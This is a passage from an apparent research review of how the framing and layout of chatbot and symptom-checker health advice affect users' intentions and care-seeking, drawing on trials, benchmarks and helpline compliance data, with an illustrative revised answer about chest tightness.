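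The finding that extra alarm adds little probably applies here too. In 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05), though the interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest benefit or a modest harm is possible. One very large negative result, from 59 previously vaccinated students in the tetanus experiment, pulls the average down, but a simple average of the other 20 samples is only about 0.06. There is therefore little support for including a sentence such as "you could be in real danger" in answer B, since the reader already knows that the cause might be their heart.

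The sizes of the effects are much harder to transfer to AI users. Most participants had agreed to read or watch something, often in a laboratory, and couldn't easily leave, but a user can close the app at any point. The experiments may therefore underestimate how many people a frightening answer drives away, especially people who would stop reading before they reached the advice. The comparison groups also differ. Many participants who didn't get the frightening message weren't thinking about the disease at all, whereas a user who gets a mild answer still has the symptom to worry about.

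Intuition is an unreliable way to fill these gaps. In *Reactions to threatening health messages*, 93 students looked at booklets about smoking or drinking, some with distressing pictures, such as a gangrenous foot, and some with milder ones. They then predicted how smokers or heavy drinkers in two earlier studies had reacted. The students expected the distressing booklets to seem more persuasive and to make people feel more at risk, but in the original smoking study, the distressing booklet had done the opposite. The students were told the real results, yet their predictions for the other set of booklets a week later were hardly better. Developers who ask people to judge which of two warnings would get a user to see a doctor may run into the same problem. However, the original studies measured opinions and perceived risk, not whether anyone quit smoking or drank less.

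A conversation also differs from a lecture because the assistant can keep responding to the user. Most experiments compare people who saw different messages, and those who feel more fear tend to be more persuaded. Bigsby and Albarracín cite newer studies that followed the same people as their fear changed. Within one person, persuasion rose with fear and then fell, as Janis and Feshbach had suspected. If that holds for health conversations, an assistant that repeats a warning more forcefully each time a user resists could raise the user's fear past the level at which it is most persuasive.

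The AI could instead ask what is holding the user back. But there is little guidance in the fear-appeal experiments on how to respond to the answer, because in nearly all of them each group received one fixed message.

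## How the wording and layout of an answer change what users understand and intend

A chatbot's answer depends on what the user types, whereas everyone in a lecture hall hears the same message. The user then has to find the advice in the answer. Recent trials show that both steps often go wrong.

### The Oxford trial

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest study so far of members of the public using language models to make medical decisions. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults scenarios that doctors had written, such as a new mother who was constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what the person should do. Some used a chatbot, and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or their own experience.

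Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) describes a test of three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, on ten medical scenarios ranging from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. When researchers gave them the scenarios directly, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. People who used search engines named the condition more often, in more than 40% of cases, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

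Poor communication explains most of the failure to name the condition, where users did 60 percentage points worse than the models. It explains less of the failure to choose the right care, where the gap was 12 points. Even when given the full scenario, the models recommended the wrong care in more than 40% of cases, so although clearer wording would have helped some participants follow good advice, it would have led others to follow bad advice.

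Bean and colleagues found that users often didn't know what information a model needed, and that many answers mixed good and bad advice, which users struggled to tell apart. About half the mistakes seemed to come from the users, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. One participant told a chatbot about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the right answer was gallstones. Other participants ignored a correct diagnosis.

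Laypeople may also find it hard to tell a good answer from a mediocre one. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patient-style questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, but the laypeople rated all three about equally well. ChatGPT answers that the physicians scored as more complete and accurate also tended to be harder for the laypeople to understand. The sample of laypeople was small, but the result suggests that adding correct detail to an answer may make it harder for some readers to understand.

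The models in the Oxford trial were state of the art when it ran in late 2024. OpenAI has since retired its model from the trial, and told the New York Times that current versions are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. The participants also had no symptoms of their own. Someone reading about a stranger's headache has no reason to be frightened or to play the danger down, and choosing "go to hospital" on a form doesn't commit them to going. The trial therefore measured something close to intention, and it didn't compare different wordings of the same advice.

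### Two descriptions of one headache

The two people mentioned earlier who got opposite advice about the same headache took part in this trial. Their scenario was a brain bleed that caused a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One told GPT-4o that they had a terrible headache, that light hurt their eyes and that their neck was too stiff to look down. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache, advised painkillers and rest in a dark room, and said to consult a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse. The other wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", mentioned the stiff neck and light sensitivity, and asked what to do. GPT-4o named meningitis and a brain haemorrhage as possible causes and told this person to go to the emergency room or call emergency services immediately.

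Bean blames very small differences in wording. But the second message differed from the first in at least three ways: it said the headache was sudden, called it the worst ever and asked directly what to do. GPT-4o's reply mentioned the suddenness, so that detail may have mattered most. Riddle quotes Bean as saying doctors learn to ask about symptoms that patients might not think to mention.

The two answers gave different medical advice, so this wasn't a framing effect. Rewording could not have fixed the first answer, which told someone with a life-threatening condition to rest at home. But its layout made things worse. Like answer A, it began with a harmless explanation and mentioned a professional only at the end, while the other answer opened with the action to take.

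*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this kind of problem the preformulation gap and notes that doctors close it by taking a history. In a classic study it cites, doctors read the referral letter and took a history for 80 new patients, and their diagnosis at that point matched the final one in 66 cases. This suggests that a chatbot could avoid many bad answers by asking questions first.

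### Asking before advising

Google researchers tested whether users would accept being asked questions before getting an answer. In the first of four studies in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), ten people asked about their own symptoms. They compared a prototype that answered immediately with one that asked questions for four turns first. Eight preferred the one that asked questions, and all ten answered at least one of its questions.

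In the second study, only one of ten participants directly answered the chatbot's questions. The answers were longer than in the first study, and the questions came at the end or in the middle. Some participants hadn't noticed them, and one took them for rhetorical questions to think about. Yet participants said they valued long, comprehensive answers. So a developer who asked users only whether they liked an answer would not learn that they had missed part of it. The two studies used different people and prototypes, so length and placement may not explain the whole difference.

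Sayres and colleagues then had 130 people use both a chatbot trained to ask questions and an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order, for their own health questions. Among the conversations participants shared, the first reply contained a specific question in 88% of those with the trained chatbot and 8% of those with ordinary Gemini. Participants found the trained chatbot more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use in future. The trained chatbot also showed its best answer so far in a separate column, so part of the benefit may have come from the layout. The researchers told participants not to act on the information, and measured satisfaction rather than decisions about care.

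Asking questions before giving advice is riskier when the symptom may be urgent, because the user can leave before the advice arrives. If one in ten users closed the app at each of four questions, about 66 of 100 would see the advice (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). An assistant should therefore delay its advice only to ask a question whose answer would change that advice. For the 52-year-old, the obvious question is whether their chest is tight now, while they are resting, because the answer determines whether they should call 911 or see a doctor today.

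### Answers with competing instructions

Hua and colleagues use the term "action signal" for each part of an answer that tells the user what to do. The answer to the dizzy user in their benchmark, CARE-Bench, contains three kinds: self-care advice, a conditional warning to call 911, and a request for information. The request for information was the right next step, but it begins only after about 160 words. Reading that many words takes about 40 seconds at the average speed Hua and colleagues cite, 238 words a minute, and a dizzy person may well read more slowly.

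The answer also gives conflicting signals. It advises calling 911 if the dizziness is new or severe, so someone who is dizzy for the first time could conclude that they need an ambulance. It then lists poor sleep and standing up too quickly as common causes. Users can focus on whichever part fits their fear or their wish to be calm.

Hua and colleagues built 500 cases from medical dialogues and patients' questions to find out how often models choose the right action. In each case, the patient reveals information in up to three stages, and the right action can change from one stage to the next. The researchers tested 11 models on 269 stages, first with no instruction and then with a short one to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The table gives the average share of answers that matched the right action.

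| Right action at that stage | No instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more information | 19.0% | 33.5% |
| Self-care or monitoring | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| See a professional, not urgently | 47.8% | 73.4% |
| Get urgent care | 72.9% | 75.8% |

Models did worst on cases that didn't include enough information. The correct response was a follow-up question, and the most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent visit. Models also recommended non-urgent visits in many urgent cases, so a user would have learned that they needed a doctor but not how soon.

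The instruction was mostly about style, but it changed the medical advice. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend professional care in 5.5% of the cases that needed it, down from 23.3% without it. It also recommended unneeded or premature care in 56.9% of the other cases, up from 43.1%. Researchers who test framing by asking a model to write the same answer in a more direct style therefore have to check that the advice stayed the same.

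The benchmark relies heavily on GPT-5.5, which helped write the cases, classified every answer and was one of the models tested. Two human reviewers agreed with its classifications 95% and 85% of the time. The researchers also limited answers to roughly 225 words, which may have cut off 14% of those written without the instruction and removed advice that would have come late. No patient read any of the answers, so the small second study by Sayres and colleagues is still the best evidence that users miss a badly placed question.

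### How soon and where

Nearly every chatbot answer about symptoms mentions a doctor. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues put 227 real patients' questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised consulting a professional, either outright or if the symptoms persisted or got worse.

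The advice became more urgent as the cases became more serious, but the match was loose in GPT-4o's answers. GPT-4o gave urgent advice in only 23 answers, 2 of them to low-urgency questions, so at least 19 of the 40 high-urgency questions got no urgent advice. It also told at least 52 of the 77 low-urgency patients outright to see a professional. These counts are approximate because GPT-4o also rated the answers, and its ratings of its own answers agreed only moderately with doctors' ratings.

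If an AI advises almost everyone to see a doctor, users can't tell from that advice whether their own case is serious. They have to judge that from how soon and where it advises them to go. Reis and colleagues scored only the strongest advice in each answer, wherever it appeared. Grok 3's answers averaged 785 words, and urgent advice in the last line would have scored the same as urgent advice in the first.

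The feature with the best behavioral evidence is a specific place and time. It was part of the package that raised vaccination in the tetanus experiment, and writing down a date and time raised vaccination in the flu trial by Milkman and colleagues. But the employees in that trial chose their own time, and a user may resist a chatbot's instruction to go today.

### Whether users believe a warning more than reassurance

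Users may find prominent warnings overblown. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg tested what people believe by showing 1,502 US adults conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. In one, the person had chest discomfort. Some participants saw advice to get emergency care immediately. Others saw advice to manage acid reflux, because the details made a heart attack unlikely.

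The researchers classed the reflux advice as accurate but counterintuitive. Participants rated it 0.48 points less credible than the emergency advice on a five-point scale. For a question about diet and cholesterol, counterintuitive advice was only 0.20 points less credible. Because participants found the reassuring advice about chest symptoms harder to believe, an assistant may need to explain itself more carefully when it tells someone with chest discomfort to stay at home than when it sends them to a doctor.

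This counts against the idea that a warning about the heart will seem exaggerated to most people. But the participants were judging advice to someone else, and people may be quicker to send a stranger to hospital than to go themselves. The experiment also compared two different recommendations, so it doesn't show whether wording the same recommendation more alarmingly would make it less credible.

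Participants also rated advice higher when it was attributed to a human nurse (3.53) than to ChatGPT (3.21) or an "AI nurse" described as custom-trained on medical data (3.13). Presenting the AI as a health specialist therefore did not improve ratings on average, although people who were more sceptical of medicine tended to see the AI nurse as more competent.

### AI messages about screening and depression

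Other experiments have tested whether AI messages change what people intend to do. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) recruited 915 US adults aged 45 to 75 who had never had bowel cancer screening. Each person got an unrelated story, expert-written patient material, a single GPT-4.1 message tailored to their age and gender, or a conversation with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The chatbot used motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people put their own reasons for change into words. Before and after, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they intended to have a stool test or a colonoscopy within a year.

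Compared with the unrelated story, both AI formats raised intentions to take a stool test by about 13 or 14 points, and the expert material raised them by 7.5. The AI formats also raised intentions to have a colonoscopy compared with the story, but no more than the expert material did. The chatbot had no detectable advantage over the single message for either test, though participants spent about three minutes longer with it. The trial was too small to show that the two AI formats worked equally well.

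The AI versions differed from the expert material in several ways at once, including tailoring, reading level and how directly they addressed the reader, so the trial can't show which feature helped. They had an advantage only for the less invasive test, perhaps because that step is easier to take. If so, better wording might do more to persuade someone to call a nurse line than to spend a night in an emergency department. The single messages also rarely mentioned cost or insurance, which keep many people from getting care.

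Sehgal and colleagues didn't measure completed screening, and a rise of 13 points on an intention scale doesn't mean that 13 more people in 100 will be screened. They cite two earlier studies of chatbots about HPV vaccination. In one, a two-week programme for parents tripled the share of adolescents who got vaccinated or had an appointment, compared with no intervention. In the other, a three-minute conversation did no better than a factsheet that took the same time to read.

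An experiment on depression shows why findings from posters and leaflets may not carry over to chatbots. Earlier research had found that people with depressive symptoms respond better to a printed message that seems to be about someone else. Shi, Xu and Chen (2025), in *Tweaking the Messages and Approaching the Glass Box*, tested this with a chatbot and 374 US adults. The chatbot talked about depression as something that either the user or other people might have. It said its information came either from health professionals or from its own online search.

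Talking about other people reduced resistance only among participants without signs of depression, and only when the chatbot said it had gathered the information itself. It didn't reduce resistance among the 104 participants with such signs. Shi and colleagues suggest that a private conversation feels personal even when it is about someone else. The effect appeared in one subgroup, so it needs to be replicated before anyone designs a chatbot around it.

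Participants trusted the chatbot slightly more when its information came from professionals (8.33 compared with 7.97 out of 10), and those who trusted it more had better attitudes to seeking help. But the source of the information had no statistically significant overall effect on attitudes. Participants also rated the value of turning to friends and family, not whether they would contact a clinician, so the study provides little evidence about actual help-seeking. The researchers had excluded anyone with a diagnosis of depression or recent professional help for it.

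Tone has had even less testing. Gomez, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *How large language model-powered conversational agents influence decision making*, had 49 people rate the urgency of written cases from 0 to 100, consult a GPT-4 chatbot with either a rational or an empathic manner, and rate the cases again. They measured how far the advice moved people with the formula

weight of advice = |final rating − first rating| / |advice − first rating|

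Someone who first rates a case at 40, gets advice equivalent to 62.5 and moves to 55 gives the advice a weight of 15/22.5, or about 0.67. The chatbot's manner made no significant difference. Less confident people moved more, so the wording of an answer may matter most to users who are unsure.

The sample was too small to rule out a useful effect of tone. The formula also doesn't account for direction, so someone who moved away from the advice, from 40 to 25, would get the same 0.67 as someone who moved towards it. The score could therefore hide a backfire, which is the effect in dispute for fear appeals.

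### Odds, disease names, consequences and doubt

Developers can also change how an answer states the odds, names the disease, describes the consequences and expresses uncertainty. None of these experiments with AI isolated the effects of the first three, so the choices below are based mostly on reasoning.

Suppose 5 in 100 people with a certain symptom have a serious illness. An answer could say that serious illness is "unlikely", that 5 in 100 people have it, or that 95 in 100 don't. "Unlikely" leaves readers to supply their own number. One reader may take it to mean one in a thousand and stay home, while another takes it to mean one in four and panics. Giving a number avoids this, but the number has to be accurate, and Yamin and colleagues found that most models' probabilities were poorly calibrated.

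An accurate number can also undermine correct advice. For someone who thinks a miss is 199 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for seeing a doctor is a 0.5% chance, so a 5% chance is ten times the threshold. But a reader may see only a 95% chance of wasting an evening. An assistant that gives the number should explain why doctors want to check people at that risk.

Naming a disease gives the user a word to repeat to a nurse and explains the urgency. It can also make the user dread that disease, as it did for the patients who delayed reporting symptoms because they feared cancer itself. For the 52-year-old, "this could be your heart" is short and clearly serious. "Narrowed heart arteries" describes something that doctors can look for and treat, and the sentence saying so belongs next to that phrase.

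The same consequence can be worded as a gain or a loss. "Getting checked today gives doctors a chance to prevent a heart attack" describes a gain, and "If you don't get checked today, doctors may miss the chance to prevent a heart attack" describes the matching loss. Bigsby and Albarracín found that fear appeals work better when they say the action is effective, but this doesn't show which wording is better, because those messages contained extra information. A proper test would give the same information in both forms. The gain wording seems better for answer B, which is already alarming enough but doesn't mention what a doctor can do.

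Doubt is the hardest of the four to word well, because a user can take it as permission to wait. Reis and colleagues cite research suggesting that disclaimers alone hardly change what users think or do, but they also cite a study in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a professional. "I'm not a doctor" is true but gives the 52-year-old no next step. The AI can instead say that nobody can identify the cause from a description, so a doctor has to check, which makes the same doubt a reason to go.

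### Answer B, revised

Answer B told the 52-year-old that the tightness could be their heart and that they could be in real danger, but it didn't tell them what to do. The revision below keeps the same possible causes. Both versions illustrate wording and are not clinical guidance.

> Is your chest tight now, while you are resting? If so, call 911.
>
> If not, a doctor still needs to check it today, because this could be your heart. Call your doctor's office now and say that you have new chest tightness when you climb stairs. If the office is closed or can't see you today, go to the nearest emergency department. If the tightness comes on at rest, or lasts more than five minutes after you stop, call 911.
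>
> Tightness on the stairs can mean narrowed heart arteries, which can lead to a heart attack. Doctors can test for narrowed arteries and treat them. A strained muscle or acid reflux often causes the same feeling, but nobody can tell which it is from a description.

The table shows what supports each change. "Judgement" means that the evidence so far doesn't test whether the change affects intentions or care.

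| Change to answer B | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Says where to go and how soon | Behaviour | More people got vaccinated when they had a specific plan |
| Says that doctors can treat the cause | Intention, pooled with some behaviour | Fear appeals had a larger average effect when they said the action works |
| Drops "You could be in real danger" | Intention, pooled with attitudes and behaviour | Very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones |
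| Opens with a question that could change the advice | Judgement | Sayres and colleagues found that users liked such questions, but didn't measure decisions |
| Puts the action before the explanation | Judgement | Hua and colleagues show how a late instruction can get buried |
| Gives the user words for the phone call | Judgement | It should make the call easier |
| Says when to call 911 | Judgement | The user doesn't have to decide during an attack |
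| Says that a description can't identify the cause | Judgement | The evidence on disclaimers is mixed |

Even the first row comes from people who felt well and were deciding about a vaccine. As with answer C, the word "today" means that change alters the medical advice as well as the wording. To test the wording alone, a researcher would have to advise seeing a doctor today in both versions and vary only the phrasing.

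The revision doesn't ask what might stop the user from going, although that would be useful to know. At the end of the answer, the question could go as unnoticed as those in the second Google study, and it would draw attention away from the instruction to call now. The assistant could ask it in the next message instead.

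## What people do after a symptom checker or chatbot advises them

People who open a symptom checker usually have symptoms and a real decision to make, unlike most participants in the experiments on wording. Several studies asked these users about their plans before or after the advice, and a few also checked what they did afterward.

### Plans before and after the advice

Winn, Somai and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Use of Online Symptom Checkers With Patients’ Plans*, analysed 158,083 sessions on Buoy Health, a free American symptom checker that asks its questions in a chat. Buoy asked users at the start and end of each session what care they meant to seek. The share who were unsure fell from 34% to 21%. In the roughly 91,000 sessions where users named a level of care both times, 32% switched to less urgent care, 4% switched to more urgent care, and the rest kept to their plan.

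At face value, this means Buoy calmed people far more often than it alarmed them, but the 32% figure for switching to less urgent care is probably too high. Buoy offered "self-treatment" and "watch and wait" only in the final question, so someone who had meant to stay at home all along may have picked a doctor's visit at the start for lack of a better option, and then counted as switching. It's impossible to say how much this raised the figure. Users also answered both questions in only 12% of sessions.

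*Patients’ Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment* (Miller, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) found much less change among patients who tried Ada, the app from the Berlin trial, in the waiting room of a South London GP clinic. Of the 494 who answered a question about whether Ada would have changed what they did, 86% said it wouldn't have, and 13% said they would have chosen something milder, such as a pharmacy or a later appointment. Younger patients were more open to changing their minds (11 of 50 aged 18 to 24, and none of 28 aged 70 or over). Like the Berlin patients, these people had already sought help, so the study left out anyone an app might have kept at home.

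Arellano Carmona, Chittamuru and colleagues (2022), in *Health Information Seeking From an Intelligent Web-Based Symptom Checker*, surveyed 2,437 Buoy users just after their sessions. About three-quarters of those who answered the question meant to follow Buoy's recommendation. Their intentions were strongest when the recommendation was to watch and wait, and weakest when it was to see a primary care doctor within one or two days. For ethical reasons, the researchers excluded everyone advised to go to an emergency room or call an ambulance, so the survey doesn't show how people respond to the most alarming advice.

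### From plans to actions

For years there was very little evidence on what users did after getting advice. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* (Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 27 studies and found only two that reported whether people followed the advice or meant to.

In an evaluation of online triage pilots by the National Health Service (NHS) in England, most users in Suffolk and London planned to do what the tool advised. But those told to call 999, the British emergency number, or go to an emergency department tended to plan on seeing a GP instead or, in Suffolk, on looking after themselves. The evaluation gave no figures for this tendency.

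The other study followed users of a Dutch triage website. Only 35 people answered the follow-up survey, and 20 of them (57%) said they had followed the advice. With so few replies, the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 70%. People who had ignored the advice may also have been less willing to reply. The website advised 85% of its users to see a doctor, including some whose symptoms suited self-care, so at least some of those who stayed at home were probably right to do so.

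*Examining GP online consultation in a primary care setting*, a small study in the English East Midlands, had a similar result for urgent advice. Of the 40 patients advised to seek urgent or emergency care, 16 did. Another 25 patients sought urgent care without being advised to.

### The ESSENCE study

*From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of what symptom-checker users did. It reports on ESSENCE, a study in Portugal of 1,470 adults who used the symptom checker Ada through the app of CUF, the country's largest private healthcare network. Each person said what care they planned to seek, answered Ada's questions and read a report that listed likely conditions and recommended a level of care. They then stated their plan again before the app showed them buttons for CUF's services, such as booking a video consultation.

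The researchers searched CUF's records for visits in the next 14 days and emailed a survey to people who had none. They learned what 721 people had done, 529 from the records and 192 from the survey.

Right after reading the report, 9.4% of users moved to a more urgent plan and 8.2% to a less urgent one. These users had the same options both times, so the near balance is another reason to distrust Buoy's 32%. Of the 717 people whose first plan and behaviour over the following two weeks were both known, only 41% followed that plan. A slightly higher share, 45%, followed the plan they gave after reading the report.

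| Level of care | Planned before using Ada | Actual behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 16.3% | 42.1% |
| Specialist | 49.7% | 29.8% |
| Emergency care | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Home or pharmacist | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Not sure | 13.0% | – |

Three senior CUF doctors judged which level of care each visit had required, without knowing what the patients had planned or what Ada had recommended. Among 382 people who had a non-emergency visit, 29.8% had planned appropriate care at the start, and 64.4% of the 382 received appropriate care.

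That is a large improvement, but most of it came after people had read the report and restated their plans. Among the 363 people with ratings for both plans, the share with an appropriate plan rose only from 30.0% to 35.3%. The rest of the gain came after users had seen the booking buttons, learned which appointments were free, and had up to two weeks for their symptoms to change. Cotte and colleagues had no data on who clicked which button, and they attribute the result to the whole package rather than to Ada's advice. After accounting for users' plans, they also found that people who got appropriate advice from Ada were not significantly more likely to get appropriate care.

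The improvement also came mostly from a change in which doctor people saw. Many switched from a specialist to primary care, while the share who stayed at home barely changed. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether a worrying answer leads people to see a doctor when they otherwise wouldn't.

Unlike the hospital experiment in *Directional AI Advice*, ESSENCE had no control group, so it can't show what the same people would have done without Ada. For example, someone who planned to see a specialist might have switched to a GP anyway because the GP could see them sooner.

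The sample was also unusual. About 4% of the 33,746 people invited enrolled, and they had to agree to share their report with a CUF doctor, which mostly makes sense for someone who intends to see one. The researchers never learned what 749 of the 1,470 did. The doctors couldn't rate people who stayed at home, because there were no notes about them. Ten of the eleven authors worked for Ada or CUF, though CUF's statistician checked the analysis independently of Ada.

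### Did emergency visits go up?

Emergency care rose from 13.4% to 21.2%, and 93 of the 152 people who went had not planned to. Someone who thinks assistants warn too much might cite this rise as evidence.

But the way the researchers traced people could have produced a rise by itself. Visits to a CUF emergency department appeared in the records automatically, while people who had planned an emergency visit and then stayed at home were counted only if they answered an email. Emergency use may hardly have risen. If none of the 749 untraced people went to an emergency department, then 152 of all 1,470 participants did, or 10.3%, which is close to the 9.4% who had planned to among the 1,338 people who stated both plans.

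The doctors rated 132 emergency visits and judged 95 of them (72%) appropriate. In 54 of those 95, the patient had not originally planned to seek emergency care. These 54 cases are the most relevant in the study to the argument for more warnings, but the data can't show whether Ada's report or worsening symptoms led the patients to go.

Of the 96 people who had planned an emergency visit, 37 went elsewhere or stayed at home. The doctors could rate 29 of these cases and thought 27 hadn't needed emergency care. Of the other two patients, one had pneumonia and one had a suspected broken wrist. Ada had recommended emergency care to both, but one saw a primary care doctor and the other a specialist.

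### Advice from GPT-4o

Symptom checkers ask fixed questions and give short reports, so their users may behave differently from people who have talked a problem over with a chatbot. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal problem about health, work or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the chatbot's advice. For health problems the figure was 73.0%.

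In the hobby group, 59.5% also reported following advice. The gap of 16 percentage points is more informative than the 75.6% because it allows for how readily people say they took advice of any kind. But the gap doesn't measure help-seeking, since a participant who went to bed earlier would count the same as one who saw a cardiologist. The researchers also relied on what people remembered and chose to report.

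The trial also provides evidence on whether warnings should come with an action. The researchers instructed some versions of the chatbot to give actionable advice and others to give general advice, and people were about equally likely to follow either. However, the instruction to give actionable advice only slightly increased the number of concrete suggestions, so the two groups had fairly similar conversations. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user slightly raised the share who followed its advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

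People who had discussed a problem and received advice felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than people who had chatted about hobbies, but by the follow-up the two groups had equal well-being. The lack of a lasting benefit matters less for someone with chest tightness, who should see a doctor even if doing so doesn't improve their mood. The participants were a general sample, not people with worrying symptoms, and a filter removed potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them.

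### How many AI users see a clinician

Polls cover people who chose to ask an AI about their own health. KFF (2026) surveyed 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026. Of the 407 who had asked an AI about physical health, 58% followed up with a provider (margin of error ±6 points). Of the 234 who had asked about mental health, 42% followed up with a professional (±8 points).

Young adults were less likely to see a doctor after using AI. Among people aged 18 to 29, 36% had used AI for physical health, and 21% had done so without seeing a doctor afterwards. So about 58% of the young users didn't follow up, compared with about 42% of users of all ages. Access to care is probably part of the reason, though young people also have fewer illnesses that need a doctor. KFF found that 38% of AI health users under 30 said a major reason they turned to AI was that they had no regular provider or couldn't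 get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over.

Income makes a similar difference. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 32% of recent users in households earning under $24,000 turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more.

KFF's 58% may also include people who had booked an appointment before they asked the AI, and people who went even though its answer was reassuring.

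### Do people follow urgent advice less often?

In the NHS pilots, people seemed reluctant to follow the most urgent advice. Several other sources can show whether this is a general pattern. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent Across Two Generations*, the Symptomate study, reports what users intended to do after each level of advice. *A scoping review on the use and usefulness of online symptom checkers* reports the intentions of people who used a Dutch triage app.

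Telephone helplines have much better records, although a person gives the advice. Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues (2022), in *To what extent do callers follow the advice given*, linked calls to NHS 111, England's line for urgent but non-emergency problems, to later use of urgent care in London. Their data covered 3.6 million episodes and included the advice given in a third of them. *Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older* similarly linked calls to later care in Australia, where the records also included ordinary doctors' visits.

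The table shows the share of people who followed each kind of advice or intended to.

| Source | Measure | Self-care | See a doctor | Emergency care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arellano Carmona and colleagues | Intention | 88% | 61–77% | Not surveyed |
| Symptomate questionnaire | Intention | 62% | 32–33% | 11% emergency room, 5% ambulance |
| Symptomate chatbot | Intention | 85% | 29–31% | 24% emergency room, 12% ambulance |
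| Dutch triage app | Intention | 67% self-care, 56% wait and see | 75% own GP, 61% out-of-hours care | – |
| East Midlands online consultations | Later care | 13 of 19 | 50 of 75 | 16 of 40 |
| Nakubulwa and colleagues | Records | 83% | 35% | 42% emergency department, 69% ambulance |
| Australian helpline | Records | 78% | 65% | 69% |

In most rows, people follow reassuring advice more often than advice to get care, but their willingness doesn't fall steadily as the advice gets more urgent. Buoy users were more willing to see someone the same day (77%) than within one or two days (61%), and Australian callers went to an emergency department at least as readily as they went to a doctor. Users of the Dutch app were least willing to wait and see.

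Part of the pattern comes from how researchers measure compliance. In the helpline studies, they counted callers as following self-care advice if the records showed no prompt visit afterwards, so doing nothing counted as compliance. If 30 of every 100 callers would see a doctor whatever the advice, 70% would appear to follow advice to stay at home and 30% would appear to follow advice to go, even if the advice influenced nobody. The London records also left out daytime GP appointments, so the 35% figure for seeing a doctor is far too low.

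Callers were more likely to go to an emergency department when they were advised to. In London, 42% of callers given that advice went, compared with 5% of those advised to care for themselves. In Australia, the figures were about 66% and 5% within 24 hours. The callers who got urgent advice presumably had worse symptoms, which explains some of the gap, but these figures don't suggest that people generally disregard urgent advice.

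The two Symptomate rows are the table's closest test of framing. The questionnaire and the chatbot ran on the same medical engine, so they differed mainly in how they asked questions and presented the result. The chatbot's users were more willing to follow both self-care and emergency advice, though no more willing to see a doctor. If the conversational format caused this, presentation matters a good deal for both the least and the most urgent advice. But users chose which version to use, and only about 17% of people who started the chatbot finished it and answered the survey, compared with 4% for the questionnaire. People who quit partway or skipped the survey may also be less inclined to follow the advice. The study's authors work for Infermedica, which makes both versions.

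### Why people don't follow urgent advice

Users may not believe the advice. According to the scoping review, people often thought emergency recommendations were inappropriate and unnecessary because the algorithms were so cautious. Some users of the Dutch app who rejected its advice said they couldn't describe their complaint accurately. The review also cites a comparison in which 67.5% of people followed advice from NHS 111's online service and 88% followed its telephone advice. The two services may attract different people, but the gap suggests that people take a warning more seriously when it comes from a person.

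Some people also believe their symptoms are more serious than the advice suggests, and seek more urgent care. Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, found that 11% of patients in Yorkshire and the Humber went to an emergency department although the helpline had advised self-care or primary care. In the Australian study, about a third of callers advised to see a doctor within a day went to an emergency department instead.

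Cost and effort are a second explanation. Among Buoy users advised to see someone soon, those with health insurance had 2.2 times the odds of intending to go, and those with a regular provider had 1.6 times the odds. If half of the uninsured users meant to go, about 69% of otherwise similar insured users would. Cost can't be the only reason people don't follow advice, because NHS care is free and many London callers still didn't go where the helpline sent them. Effort may explain why more of them followed ambulance advice (69%) than advice to go to an emergency department (42%), since the call handler can send the ambulance and the caller only has to wait. This fits the view that people respond to a warning when the next step is easy, although callers who needed an ambulance were probably also sicker.

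None of these studies measured whether the advice frightened people away. Luettgau and colleagues found that participants were least likely to report following advice on problems they rated as very severe (62%). Fear could explain that, but very severe problems may also be harder to act on. Buoy users who felt calmer and more encouraged after their session were more likely to intend to seek care, but this is weak evidence about fear because one scale measured both relief from anxiety and encouragement to seek help.

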